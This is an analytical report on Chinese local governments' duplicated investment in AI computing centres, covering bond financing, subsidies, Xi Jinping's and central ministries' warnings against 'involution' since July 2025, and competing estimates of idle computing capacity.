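# Beijing's warnings against AI overinvestment, and whether economics or safety restrains Chinese AI spending

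## How Chinese local governments come to build the same industries

China's central government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority but leaves much of the building to local governments. Provinces, cities and counties build data centres, buy stakes in AI firms and subsidise companies that use AI. Officials refer to data-centre capacity as computing power (*suanli*) and often measure it in petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The typical local project is an intelligent computing centre, a data centre built around AI chips. In *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, an essay on local governments and AI, the economist Sheng (2026) cites a count of nearly 150 such centres in operation in November 2024 and almost 400 more under construction or planned. Local governments and the companies that borrow for them made up about 35% of the investors.

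In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and central officials have repeated the warning since. Before the AI boom, local governments had already duplicated one another's investments in electric cars and solar panels. This duplication is unplanned and happens because several hundred local governments respond to the same signals at the same time.

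### From a slogan to a building site

Beijing usually first signals its priorities to local governments with a phrase. In 2023 Xi began to speak of "new quality productive forces", meaning growth led by advanced technology, and local officials understood that they should promote it. Chinascope's *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments for Over-Focusing on “New Energy” and AI* cites analysts who trace the local rush into new energy and AI to that call. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy.

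Ministries then turn phrases into lists of industries. Trial rules that appeared in January 2026, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), require government investment funds at every level to choose industries that national catalogues class as "encouraged" and to fit national plans. The rules are meant to stop localities from copying one another, and they leave room for provincial specialities. But when 31 provincial-level governments choose industries from the same catalogues, many will choose the same ones.

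Cities turn the list into numerical targets. In June 2026 Chongqing, a very large municipality in the south-west, adopted a plan for a "new-energy computing hub" (Chongqing Municipal Government, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026). The plan assigns tasks to named municipal bureaus, and its targets for 2027 include 100,000 petaflops of AI computing, 100 settings where AI is used and more than 10,000 firms that use computing power. That capacity would equal about a twentieth of the national total for June 2026, which was 2.185 million petaflops according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Some of it may be in distant Xinjiang, where Chongqing encourages firms to help build a computing base. Lichuan, a small city in Hubei province, also has its own AI computing centre, and Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns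 and counties have beaten some major cities to new data centres.

Local leaders have personal reasons to build the same industries. The Party appoints them from above and moves them every few years, so a mayor's career depends on the growth figures and projects that superiors can see. Sheng describes an ingrained belief that political achievement means launching more projects, and urges the central government to assess localities on how efficiently they use computing power rather than on scale, as it does now. A mayor who opens a computing centre gets the credit at once, while a successor usually has to deal with any later losses.

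Falling land revenue adds to the pressure. For two decades local governments sold land-use rights to property developers and spent the proceeds on roads and other works, which raised the value of the next plots. Land revenue fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.15 trillion in 2025, according to Wright (2026) in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay*, a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group. Sheng says many local governments now hope AI infrastructure will replace property, but thinks they are mistaken. A centre with about a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen people to run it, and it brings none of the spending on furniture and appliances that follows a new flat.

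Cities make similar offers to win firms. A city may sell land cheaply, refund part of its own share of a company's taxes, arrange low-priced electricity and pay a subsidy when the company moves in. Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted south-western province, competes on its natural advantages, which TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* lists as cool weather, cheap land and abundant renewable power. Residents have gained some jobs and better infrastructure, but researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) expect limited economic benefit from the data centres themselves.

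A city can also invest in the company through a guidance fund, a state fund that takes stakes in firms to build up a chosen industry. These funds have often had a local-investment ratio, which requires whoever manages or receives the money to invest a set multiple of it in the city. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) told governments not to set up funds for the purpose of attracting investment, and encouraged them to reduce or drop the ratios. Both practices were probably fairly common, since the office saw a need to address them.

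### Involution

Each offer makes sense for the city that makes it, because the company would otherwise go to a neighboring city. But when every city matches the offer, the company collects more public money and no city gains an advantage. Chinese officials now call this involution (*neijuan*, literally "rolling inward"), meaning competition in which everyone spends more or cuts prices further and nobody gains. They also use the term "disorderly competition" for duplicated projects, subsidy contests and pricing below cost.

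"Involution" was an academic term before it entered politics. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz used it in 1963 to describe rice farming in Java, where villages absorbed more and more labour without raising output per person, and historians later applied the idea to Chinese peasant agriculture. Around 2020, Chinese students and office workers took up the Chinese term, *neijuan*, as slang for working longer hours and preparing more for exams while competing for the same number of good grades and promotions.

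The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, adopted the term on 30 July 2024, when it called for stronger self-discipline within industries to prevent "involution-style" vicious competition. This put the responsibility mainly on companies. In December 2024 the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's annual meeting on the economy, called for a comprehensive clean-up of such competition and for regulating the conduct of local governments as well as firms. Premier Li's annual government report to the legislature, *政府工作报告* (2025), included the clean-up in the work programme for 2025.

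### Paying for a computing centre

Before a revised budget law took effect in 2015, Chinese local governments could rarely borrow in their own name. They set up companies that they owned, called local government financing vehicles, to borrow and build on their behalf. These vehicles still do much of this work, and a city that wants an intelligent computing centre often gives the job to one of them or to another local state company.

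The company then needs both capital and bank loans. Chinese rules require an investor to put up a minimum share of a project's cost as capital, commonly a fifth, before banks lend the rest. At a fifth, a centre that costs 1 billion yuan would need 200 million yuan of capital and could borrow 800 million. A city whose land income has halved has more trouble raising the capital than the loan.

Special-purpose bonds can help pay for local projects. Provinces issue the bonds and pass the proceeds to cities and counties for particular projects. Income from the project and certain local government revenues, chiefly from land sales, are supposed to repay them, according to Caixin's *China's Rising Local Government Bond Risks Spur Policy Changes* (2025). Cao's *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望* (2026) reports that 40.21 trillion yuan of these bonds were outstanding in mid-2026, and that the central government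 allowed 4.4 trillion yuan of new ones for the year. Those sums cover every kind of public works, of which computing is only one.

To qualify, a project needs a forecast that its income will cover the debt, but the margin can be thin. For a set of standardised factories in Shanzhou, a district in central China, the auditors' report, *三门峡市陕州区专汽园区（西区）标准化厂房及配套设施建设项目收益与融资自求平衡专项评价报告* (2025), forecasts income of 1.21 times principal and interest. A shortfall of a little over 17% would therefore leave the project unable to pay. The auditors add the usual caution that actual results may differ materially from the forecast. Factory rents are at least familiar, whereas Sheng finds that some computing projects are built before they have customers, with no signed contracts behind their income forecasts.

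On 25 December 2024 the State Council's General Office published new rules for these bonds, known as Document 52. Localities could already plan bond-financed digital projects; Longyang, a district in Yunnan province, had drawn up a bond plan for "new infrastructure" that March. The new rules added "computing power equipment and auxiliary equipment infrastructure" to the fields in which bond money may count as project capital, according to Jingwu Financial News' *The capital ratio for special bond projects is increased to 30%*, and raised the permitted ratio from 25% to 30%. In the example above, if bonds supplied half the capital, the city and its company would have to find only 100 million yuan of their own for a centre worth 1 billion yuan.

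The 30% ratio limits how much of a province's total project bonds may serve as capital, although Wang (2024), in *Localities get more say with special bonds*, presents it as a share of a project's total investment. Wang reports that the national figure for 2024 was only 7.6%, and that the heaviest user, Guangxi, reached 15.6%. Cheng (2025), in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*, says strict audits had made local governments hesitant. Raising the ceiling does little for provinces that were so far below the old one, though Sheng counts both changes as encouragement to local builders. The new entry for computing equipment probably mattered more, because it gave projects a source of capital they had lacked.

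Document 52 also loosened other controls. Ten provincial-level regions and the Xiong'an New Area, a new city near Beijing, could now approve their own bond projects. Projects can apply for bond funding unless they are on a "negative list", which covers government offices, vanity projects and theme parks, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). If a project earns too little to repay its bonds, the local government may cover the shortfall with subsidies or income from other bond projects. The central government was trying to revive investment in a weak economy, but the new rules also made it easier to build the kind of project it soon warned about.

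### Computing vouchers

Data centres need paying users, and cities subsidise these too. A computing voucher covers part of a company's bill for renting computing power from a data centre. The company pays a reduced price and the government makes up the difference, though in some schemes the company pays in full and claims money back. The city of Beijing commits about 100 million yuan a year (roughly 14 million dollars) to computing subsidies for firms that work with large AI models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives this as its leading example and mentions similar programmes in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and other cities. Sheng gives figures of 129 million yuan for Shenzhen and 50 million for Hubei province.

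These sums are small by the standards of AI spending. A centre with about a thousand chips in western China costs more than 30 million yuan a year to operate, according to figures Sheng cites, so Beijing's yearly budget would cover about three such centres. Vouchers do more for a young company that could not otherwise afford to adapt a model to its business. The public benefit is less certain. In a mathematical model by Qian and colleagues, computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. If a city accepts its vouchers only at local centres, part of the money supports the centres as much as the start-ups, and may hide how few customers would pay the full price.

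### Who decides

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, has the broadest remit. With the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the national energy and data agencies, it steers where data centres are built. Their project, East Data, West Computing, directs data centres to designated hubs, many in the energy-rich west. In a 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, central planners told cities to stop planning large new centres, "in principle", where existing centres open for at least a year had filled less than half their equipment racks. MIIT sets policy for the industry. It led the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a national plan that five other bodies also signed, including the central bank.

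The finance ministry controls how much each province may borrow, and it has been favouring the stronger ones. In 2025 it raised wealthy Zhejiang's new debt limit by more than a fifth (Chen Yikan, *China's Zhejiang Has New Debt Ceiling Raised by Over a Fifth*, 2025). Provinces issue the bonds, are responsible for repaying them and coordinate lower-level funds, while cities and counties find sites, own the companies and seek investors. The central government can therefore restrict funding or withhold permits, but it does not choose most projects. Even the 2025 rules on guidance funds let provinces and larger cities approve their own funds, and only counties need approval from a higher level.

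### Why failed projects stay open

In most markets, duplication falls as weaker firms close. China's leaders want this to happen, and the July 2024 Politburo meeting that adopted the term "involution" also called for easier exit for backward and inefficient capacity. But local governments have reasons to keep failing companies open. When a local company fails, the city loses jobs and tax revenue, its guidance fund may have to write off a stake, and nearby banks may be left with bad loans. Another subsidy or a renewed loan costs less than that this year, even if the total is higher over a decade.

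Wright finds that banks give a rising share of a shrinking volume of new credit to unproductive local governments and state firms, simply to keep them from collapse. In December 2025, 58% of loans carried interest at or below the benchmark rate of 3%. Wright takes this as a sign of more lending to state companies, since they and the financing vehicles can press banks for low rates. Local governments can also put off paying down their debt. Caixin reports that they usually issue new bonds to repay the principal of old ones, although the rules forbid them to cover interest this way.

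Delay is especially expensive with computing. A road still carries traffic after twenty years, but Sheng says AI equipment is written off within three to five. Special-purpose bonds often run for ten years or more, so a city can still be paying for chips it has already scrapped. Sheng wants the central government to reward localities that cancel weak projects early.

All this gives the leadership ample economic reason to want less local spending on AI, and Chinascope links Xi's question of July 2025 to worries about overcapacity, falling prices and trade disputes. But Chinese leaders also say that people must keep AI under control. Loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop it, would be a reason for restraint even if every data centre made money. The central government may also only be moving funds from weak local projects to stronger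 national ones. Its warnings restrain AI only if spending or development ends up lower than it would otherwise have been. If Beijing does restrain AI spending, is it acting for economic reasons or out of fear of the technology?

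## What Xi and the central ministries have said since July 2025

Xi Jinping and the central ministries have given economic reasons for their warnings about AI investment, and none of the main warnings mentions losing control of AI. They have also told local governments to keep building, often in the same speech or at the same briefing, so either message alone is a misleading guide to the policy.

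The worry goes back at least to March 2024, when Xi called for new quality productive forces at the legislature's annual session but told regions to choose industries that suited their own resources. He also warned them against bubbles and against everyone rushing in at once, as Xinhua recalled in *推动高质量发展，总书记强调因地制宜* (2026), a commentary on developing according to local conditions. The Chinese for rushing in, *yihong ershang*, has since become the stock phrase for the problem.

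### The question about every province

The Party held a Central Urban Work Conference in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025, its first in ten years. Xi spoke about how cities should develop now that their fastest growth is over. His audience included the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025), covers innovation, safety, green space and city governance. It does not include Xi's question about AI or any other criticism of local industrial projects.

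Two days after the conference, the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, quoted Xi on its front page complaining that when officials launch projects "it's always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". He then asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The translation comes from a Bloomberg report that Free Malaysia Today also ran as *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). Bloomberg's reporters found the bluntness unusual because state media normally publish Xi's more formal remarks.

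The newspaper's account is probably reliable. The Party's theoretical journal published the speech in January 2026 (Qiushi, 2026). In it, Xi tells cities to draw on their own resources, develop in different directions and avoid "homogeneous competition". He also says that urbanisation must not be "divorced from reality" or hurried for quick results. The *People's Daily* quoted that passage in almost the same words in July 2025, so its reporters evidently worked from the speech itself.

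In the *Qiushi* text, Xi also asks the cities to develop emerging industries, prepare for future ones and keep making breakthroughs in new quality productive forces. His reason for caution is that development should proceed gradually and fit local conditions. Bloomberg's reporters and Chinascope also link the caution to falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad, a plausible explanation that does not come from a quotation of Xi.

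Other leaders were making similar complaints that month. The Party's top economic-policy body had promised to regulate how local governments attract investment. On 16 July Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that pledged to curb "irrational competition" among electric-vehicle makers. *Qiushi* had already criticised the local practices behind "disorderly competition", including illicit subsidies, "blind" investment in favoured industries and barriers against companies from elsewhere.

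### The planning agency's briefings in August 2025

NDRC officials took up the theme at a press conference on 1 August, promising to curb disorderly competition between companies, rein in wasteful investment and set common standards for how local governments attract business. The standards would specify which practices the central government encourages and which it prohibits, according to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025). The NDRC said they were needed because some local practices distort the national market and undermine fair competition. The promise applied to business promotion in general, so it would cover tax refunds for AI companies as well as for battery makers.

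On 29 August Zhang Kailin, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke specifically about AI while explaining the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council had published earlier that week. Zhang wanted regions to set complementary priorities while "firmly avoiding disorderly competition and blind expansion", as Nurmamat translates it in *China doubles down on AI*. Fortune reports that Zhang rejected a "follow-the-crowd" approach, which is probably another translation of *yihong ershang*.

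Zhang's stated reason was that provinces have different resources and industries, and will achieve more if they do not duplicate one another's work. Fortune reported that policymakers also wanted to avoid the kind of overcapacity that had pushed down electric vehicle prices. It noted that the NDRC did not specify which part of the AI sector needed moderation. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon fell as much as 11% that day, but the company had just warned investors about its share price, which had doubled in a month. The fall is therefore poor evidence that investors expected a cut in AI spending.

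At the same briefing, the NDRC also promised to continue computing vouchers, try out subsidies for consumers who buy AI products, and support private firms that might become "dark horses", probably a reference to start-ups such as DeepSeek. AI Plus set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which Nurmamat describes as covering AI-powered devices across industries. Provincial officials had to reach those targets without copying neighbouring provinces, and Zhang did not say how to decide which provinces should hold back.

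### The five-year plan and the annual meetings

The Party's main planning documents contain both messages, usually in separate chapters. In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The recommendations call for comprehensive action against involution-style competition in a passage on the national market, and for the full rollout of AI Plus in the passages on technology.

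The plan's outline followed in March 2026 and mainly promotes more computing. In it, the government undertakes to coordinate the building of computing facilities, the development of models and the supply of good data, according to Economic Daily's *走出算力产业发展误区* (2026), a commentary in a central newspaper on mistakes in the computing industry. The same part of the outline includes a heading about creating a "healthy and orderly" environment for digital development, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026). "Orderly" restates the complaint about disorderly competition in positive terms, but the word alone sets no limit on how much anyone may build.

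Xi was more direct at the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2025. He said he had stressed local conditions many times, and that living things are diverse and regions differ, just as some people are old and some young. He then asked why they all choose to do the same work. The Xinhua commentary on local conditions quotes the remark. His question takes the same form as the July one, but Xi was discussing regional development as a whole and named no industry.

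The official summary of that conference called for deeper action against involution-style competition, expanding AI Plus, and improving AI governance. "Governance" is the closest term to safety in the economic documents, and Chinese officials use it for anything from fake videos to the control of advanced systems. The summary does not present governance as a reason to spend less.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 January 2026, when he chaired a Politburo study session on future industries. He urged the country to use its comparative advantages and make steady progress while still seeking breakthroughs. The think tank CSIS says in the introduction to its translation, *发挥比较优势 坚持稳中求进* (2026), that these sessions can show which issues senior leaders consider important. They are a weaker guide to what any ministry will do.

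In March 2026 the premier's annual Government Work Report mentioned "computing–electricity coordination", the joint planning of data centres and power supply, for the first time. Xinhua drew attention to the phrase in *总书记考察绿色算力产业 指引因地制宜发展新质生产力* (2026), a commentary on green computing. In April the Politburo listed a national computing network among six kinds of infrastructure to strengthen, alongside water, power and logistics. The orders to build in these documents were more specific than the cautions.

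### Party newspapers turn to computing

From May 2026 the central press applied the general complaint to data centres. In its May commentary, Economic Daily warned regions against rushing in and against "low-efficiency involution", because equipment was sitting idle. Some western regions have too little local industry to use their new centres, while eastern regions are short of the advanced, fast-responding computing that their companies need. But the newspaper also called the computing boom a rare opportunity for poorer western regions, and cited with approval the plans of Ningxia, a small north-western region, to quadruple its AI computing over the five-year period.

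In June *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's propaganda department, made the same diagnosis in *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* ("Computing supply: shortage and idleness side by side", 2026). The magazine blames a structural mismatch of resources. On this view, China has too much of one kind of computing and too little of another, and a general cut would worsen the shortage.

In July, the *People's Daily* used sharper language in *谋算力也应提效能* (2026), a commentary on getting more out of computing power. Meng Fanzhe wrote that new industries must not become a "money-burning contest" to pile up capacity. As evidence that skill can replace scale, Meng cited DeepSeek, which trained a strong model for less than a tenth of what its competitors spent. But Meng also praised China for building its power system ahead of demand and argued that some spare capacity now gives the country room to develop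 later, reasoning that would also justify many half-empty data centres, at least for a few years.

### Xi in Ulanqab, October 2026

Ulanqab is a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia. It has strong wind, plenty of sun, a cool climate, stable ground and a short data connection to Beijing. By August 2026 its data centres had a capacity of 190,000 petaflops, more than 90% of it for AI. This equals about 8% of China's AI computing capacity as of June. The city had also signed 109 computing projects. Xi visited on 16 October with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and saw a restored lake, then an exhibition on computing in a high-tech zone.

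State media published two different accounts of the visit. CCTV released the official Chinese readout that evening under the title *习近平在内蒙古乌兰察布考察时强调* (2026). In it, Xi calls the national integrated computing network an important decision of the Party leadership. The network is a plan to link data centres and schedule their work as one system. Xi asks officials to run completed projects efficiently and finish the later ones on schedule. He tells computing centre managers and technicians that their industry is growing faster and has "broad prospects".

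The readout contains no warning about involution. The nearest equivalent is a closing passage in which Xi tells all regions to hold a "correct view of political achievement" and build on their own strengths. A Chinese official would recognise this as criticism of leaders who launch showy projects to win promotion. Xinhua published its English report, *Xi stresses prioritizing ecological conservation, pursuing green development* (2026), within the hour. It keeps the request to finish follow-up projects on schedule but omits the passage on political achievement.

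The warning appeared the next evening in *“有高远目标，更有耐心有定力”* ("lofty goals, but also patience and resolve") (2026), a long feature by reporters from Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Xi says in it that his biggest worry in developing new quality productive forces is still disorderly development ("最担心的还是无序发展"). He says people rush in together and in the end scatter together, which damages enthusiasm even more. He then names involution, which he describes as competing blindly and developing without regard to one's own conditions.

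The word "still" (*haishi*) suggests that Xi thought the earlier warnings had not solved the problem. He was speaking about new quality productive forces in general, including "several leading industries", and did not mention AI or data centres. But earlier in the feature he lists computing among the fields where China has caught up with or overtaken other countries, so he almost certainly meant to include it. His stated reason is economic and is about protecting the industry: investors and officials who lose money in a bust will be harder to persuade next time.

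In the same feature, Xi praises Ulanqab's computing industry as fast-growing and full of potential. The two messages are compatible if he wants data centres in places like Ulanqab and fewer in places without cheap power or nearby customers. His visit supports this reading, since he would be unlikely to tour one of the fastest-growing computing sites and ask for the remaining projects to be finished on time if he wanted less computing overall.

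Taiwan's Newtalk, in *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), called the warning rare, as Bloomberg had in July 2025. By 2026 the complaint was no longer rare for Xi, though he had not often made it while inspecting the industry. State media gave the warning little further attention. CCTV's 18 October commentary and Xinhua's 19 October commentary on local conditions both discuss the visit at length without repeating the sentence about his greatest worry.

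According to the readout, Xi asked that computing be "efficient, green and safe". Xinhua's commentary on green computing, published the morning after the visit, explains "safe" as strong defences and reliable computing. Inner Mongolia's head of emergency management took it to mean workplace safety, and promised better safety supervision for the computing industry. Neither interpretation concerns AI systems that people cannot control, though a reader looking for fear of AI could misread the word that way.

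The emergency chief's promise comes from a collection of local responses that the *Inner Mongolia Daily* published on 21 October as *践行正确政绩观 立足实际谋发展* (2026). Nearly all the officials in it repeat Xi's phrase about a correct view of political achievement. Wu Suhai, who runs the region's data bureau, promises to speed up green computing and build a nationally competitive data industry. A district energy chief in the city of Wuhai promises to keep coordinating computing and power, and points to a 400-megawatt battery project. These officials had heard a leader praise their industry, and the region does have the cheap power he was talking about. Still, no official in the collection offers to cancel a computing project.

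### The *Study Times* article of November 2026

The most detailed criticism so far appeared on 25 November in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026) ("computing supply must avoid rushing in") contrasts two groups of buyers. The big internet companies compete for advanced chips and run them at full capacity because they have models to train and services to sell. Local state companies have bought mid-range and low-end chips that cannot keep up as AI models grow.

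The article blames an "admission ticket" mentality. Early in the boom, local governments hurried to secure land and resources before they knew who would use the computing, and bought chips blindly. Moving customers' software onto those chips is difficult and expensive, so the centres struggle to find business. Local state companies must still pay for construction, power, maintenance and ageing hardware. The article warns that the resulting debts could cause financial trouble beyond the companies.

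Even so, *Study Times* does not recommend less computing. The article expects the industry to keep growing and calls for the market to play the decisive role in allocating resources, with stronger central management to prevent another rush. The financial news outlet Yicai took the article as a sign that the clean-up was reaching a decisive stage. Its editorial the next day, *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026), put most of the blame on local governments' distorted incentives and agreed that private investors should make more of the decisions.

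### How much these statements prove

A slogan such as "avoid rushing in" is weak evidence of policy, because any official can repeat it without giving up a project. Each province can assume that it refers to its neighbours, and none of the statements since July 2025 names a province that should stop. China's AI computing capacity grew about 16% between the end of March and the end of June 2026, from 1.882 million to 2.185 million petaflops, according to figures from Meng and Yicai. The central press was warning about idle centres during those months. The slogan did not stop total capacity from rising, though Beijing may want much of the increase.

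Slogans can still become policy, and "involution" began to do so in August 2025, when the NDRC promised common standards. A slogan deserves more weight once a ministry specifies what conduct it will forbid and the penalties for ignoring the ban. Some rules followed these warnings, and they are better evidence than the slogan.

A remark by Xi is good evidence of what he thinks. Editors at the *People's Daily* put his question on the front page deliberately, and provincial leaders, whose careers depend on the Party, will notice it. But the remark is only moderate evidence of policy, because it includes no task or deadline. The Ulanqab readout, in which Xi asked for projects on schedule, was more formal. Local officials can safely follow a formal instruction when it differs from an informal warning, so the readout should better predict what they build. Zhang's words in August 2025 carry far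 less authority than Xi's, but they came from an agency that helps decide where data centres go.

The *Study Times* article is weaker evidence of what the government has decided than Xi's remarks or the NDRC's briefings. Articles in the Party School's newspaper show which criticisms officials may safely make, and sometimes which ones leaders are preparing to act on, but they are not binding. This article is more useful as evidence of the problem itself, because it identifies the buyers, their mistake and who will bear the debt.

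These statements don't mention loss of control, but they mostly address officials who attract factories and approve data centres. A warning to those officials about duplicated projects would include little about dangerous AI systems even if Xi worried about both. He has discussed AI's risks elsewhere, including at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The table therefore shows the reasons leaders and official newspapers gave for these warnings, but not whether fear of the technology affects spending in other ways.

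| Date | Speaker | Target | Reason given | Loss of control mentioned in the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 July 2025 (published 17 July) | Xi, Central Urban Work Conference | Provinces all choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles | Development should be gradual and fit local conditions | No |
| 1 August 2025 | NDRC press conference | Disorderly competition, wasteful investment and local deals to attract business | Such practices distort the national market | No |
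| 29 August 2025 | Zhang Kailin, NDRC | "Disorderly competition" and blind expansion in AI | Provinces should complement one another | No |
| December 2025 | Xi, Central Economic Work Conference | Regions all doing the same work | Regions differ | No |
| May 2026 | Economic Daily commentary | Rushing in and "low-efficiency involution" in computing | Idle centres in the west, shortages in the east | No |
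| July 2026 | Meng, *People's Daily* commentary | A "money-burning contest" over capacity | Size does not guarantee efficient use | No |
| 16 October 2026 (published 17 October) | Xi, Ulanqab | Disorderly development and involution in leading industries | A rush that ends in collapse damages enthusiasm | No |
| 25 November 2026 | *Study Times* article | Blind chip purchases by local state companies | Idle equipment, local debt and financial risk | No |

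## The case that Beijing's worry is economic waste

The simplest reading of the warnings is that Chinese leaders mean what they say. They complain that local AI projects duplicate one another and leave bad debts, and outside analysts also point to falling prices and trade disputes. Economists can measure most of these harms. On this view, the harms would be reason enough for the government to want fewer local computing centres, even if none of its members worried about dangerous AI.

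The worry is also older than Xi's question of July 2025. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a body affiliated with the NDRC, said that many localities were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans. Shan warned that building too much too early could create a glut, because China had few popular uses for large AI models. Che reported the remarks later that year in *Tech war*.

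Demand has since grown more than a thousandfold, as measured by China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. Daily use rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures that the technology blog 科技四少 (2026) repeats in *警惕算力泡沫*. Many centres still stand idle, so a general shortage of customers cannot be the whole explanation.

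### Why computing is a poor replacement for property

Sheng, who heads the research institute of the China Chief Economist Forum, makes the fullest economic case against the local building rush in an August 2026 essay. Sheng disputes the belief that AI infrastructure can take over from property, arguing that a computing centre creates few jobs and little local spending. It also earns too little for its taxes to cover the city's subsidies, so the city has to keep paying. Land and buildings kept their value long enough to secure further loans, but Sheng says AI equipment is almost worthless within a few years.

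Accounting can hide the chips' loss of value for a while. According to Sheng, some cloud companies spread the cost of AI chips over six years, although the chips stay competitive for only two or three. A company that spent 600 million yuan on chips would then record a cost of 100 million a year, but if the chips last three years, the true cost is 200 million a year. The company can report a profit in the early years and discover the loss when it has to buy replacements.

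Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences reports in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026) that the largest centres, with 10,000 chips or more, usually need six to eight years to recover their investment, longer than the three to five years Sheng allows for the equipment. But Guo also reports that some high-end chips still fetch 70% of their original price after five years. Sheng's claim about worthless equipment is therefore too broad, though it may well hold for the cheaper chips that many local state companies bought.

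The comparison of jobs is also uneven, because Sheng sets the staff of one computing centre against the tens of millions who worked in property and the industries that supplied it. Computing has suppliers as well, and Sheng acknowledges that worldwide AI investment has lifted China's electronics exports. Those gains go to the places that make servers and the companies that use them, while the city that borrowed to build the centre gets little. The essay is most convincing as an argument that local governments are poor investors in computing, and less so as an argument that China as a whole has too much of it.

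Sheng describes the danger as "the right direction, overinvested" and does not want to halt the industry. He proposes an alarm system based on the utilisation rate, the share of available chip time that customers use. A region below 40% would get a yellow warning and a region below 30% a red one. Either warning would suspend approvals for new centres and reduce the region's bond quota for the following year. This would severely restrict construction, since Sheng puts the national average at 30%. No ministry has adopted the proposal.

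Early in 2026 Shi Ke, a member of China's national political advisory body, made the comparison with property more bluntly, warning that computing centres could become "digital unfinished buildings", according to 科技四少. The phrase refers to the blocks of flats that bankrupt developers abandoned across China.

Sheng does discuss one danger from AI itself, the loss of jobs among clerks and customer-service staff. The essay treats it as a threat to household income and spending and proposes retraining, so even a worry about AI's effects can fit the economic reading.

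### How much computing is idle

Published figures for idle capacity differ widely because they measure different things. The rack occupancy rate, for example, measures only the share of racks with servers installed, so it can be high even when the operator has found little work for those servers. The blog post *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) lists five measures that people in the industry call "utilisation", from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing that finds a commercial use.

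The highest figure, 71.4%, is the rack occupancy rate of computing facilities nationwide at the end of June 2026. Xie Cun, who heads the information and communications bureau at the industry ministry, gave it at a press conference on 20 July, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) reports the same date and scope. The figure includes ordinary data centres, which host websites and company records, so it is a poor guide to AI centres.

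The lower occupancy figure, about 58%, comes from the consultancy Kezhi. Sheng cites it without a date and notes that it is below the 60% that six ministries recommend for green data centres. The industry ministry had published a newer figure, well above 60%, five weeks before Sheng's essay appeared. The two figures may not show a 13-point improvement, because Kezhi counted commercial data-centre racks and the ministry counted all computing facilities. Still, Sheng's point about the threshold is out of date.

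The 30% figure is an estimate of average chip use at intelligent computing centres. Sheng attributes it to the AI research institute of Inspur, a large server maker, and Guo says the average is for 2025. Inspur has little to gain from publicising idle servers, which makes the estimate somewhat more believable, but Sheng does not explain how the institute reached it.

Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, gave a similar figure at a Shanghai industry conference in 2026. Zhang said chips carry about half of their full load on average and work at about 0.6 of their rated efficiency, which multiplies to 0.3. 科技四少 concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is idle, but this overstates the idle share. On Zhang's numbers, half the capacity has no work, and another 20% of the total is lost because chips run below their rated speed, for example while they wait for data from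 other chips. More customers would help with the idle half, but only better engineering would recover the rest, and even a busy centre loses some of it. Tencent sells computing, so Zhang had a commercial interest in making other companies' centres look inefficient.

A separate estimate of 36.8% comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT figures cited in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) show that China's intelligent computing centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion. This is the most transparent of the estimates, but it seems to leave out a lot of equipment. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours. By June 2026, China's 52 centres with more than 10,000 chips each held over 520,000 in total, although some of those centres opened after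 2025. The count may omit many of the chips that internet companies run for themselves. If those chips are as busy as Alibaba's cloud chips, almost none of which are idle according to its chief executive, the national rate would be higher than 36.8%.

Guo contrasts the 36.8% with North America, where only about 1% of data-centre space is vacant. The comparison is misleading because the Chinese figure measures unused server hours rather than unrented space. If an American company rents a hall of servers and leaves half of them idle, none of that space counts as vacant. China's rack occupancy rate would be a closer match, and it also suggests that China has far more spare room than North America.

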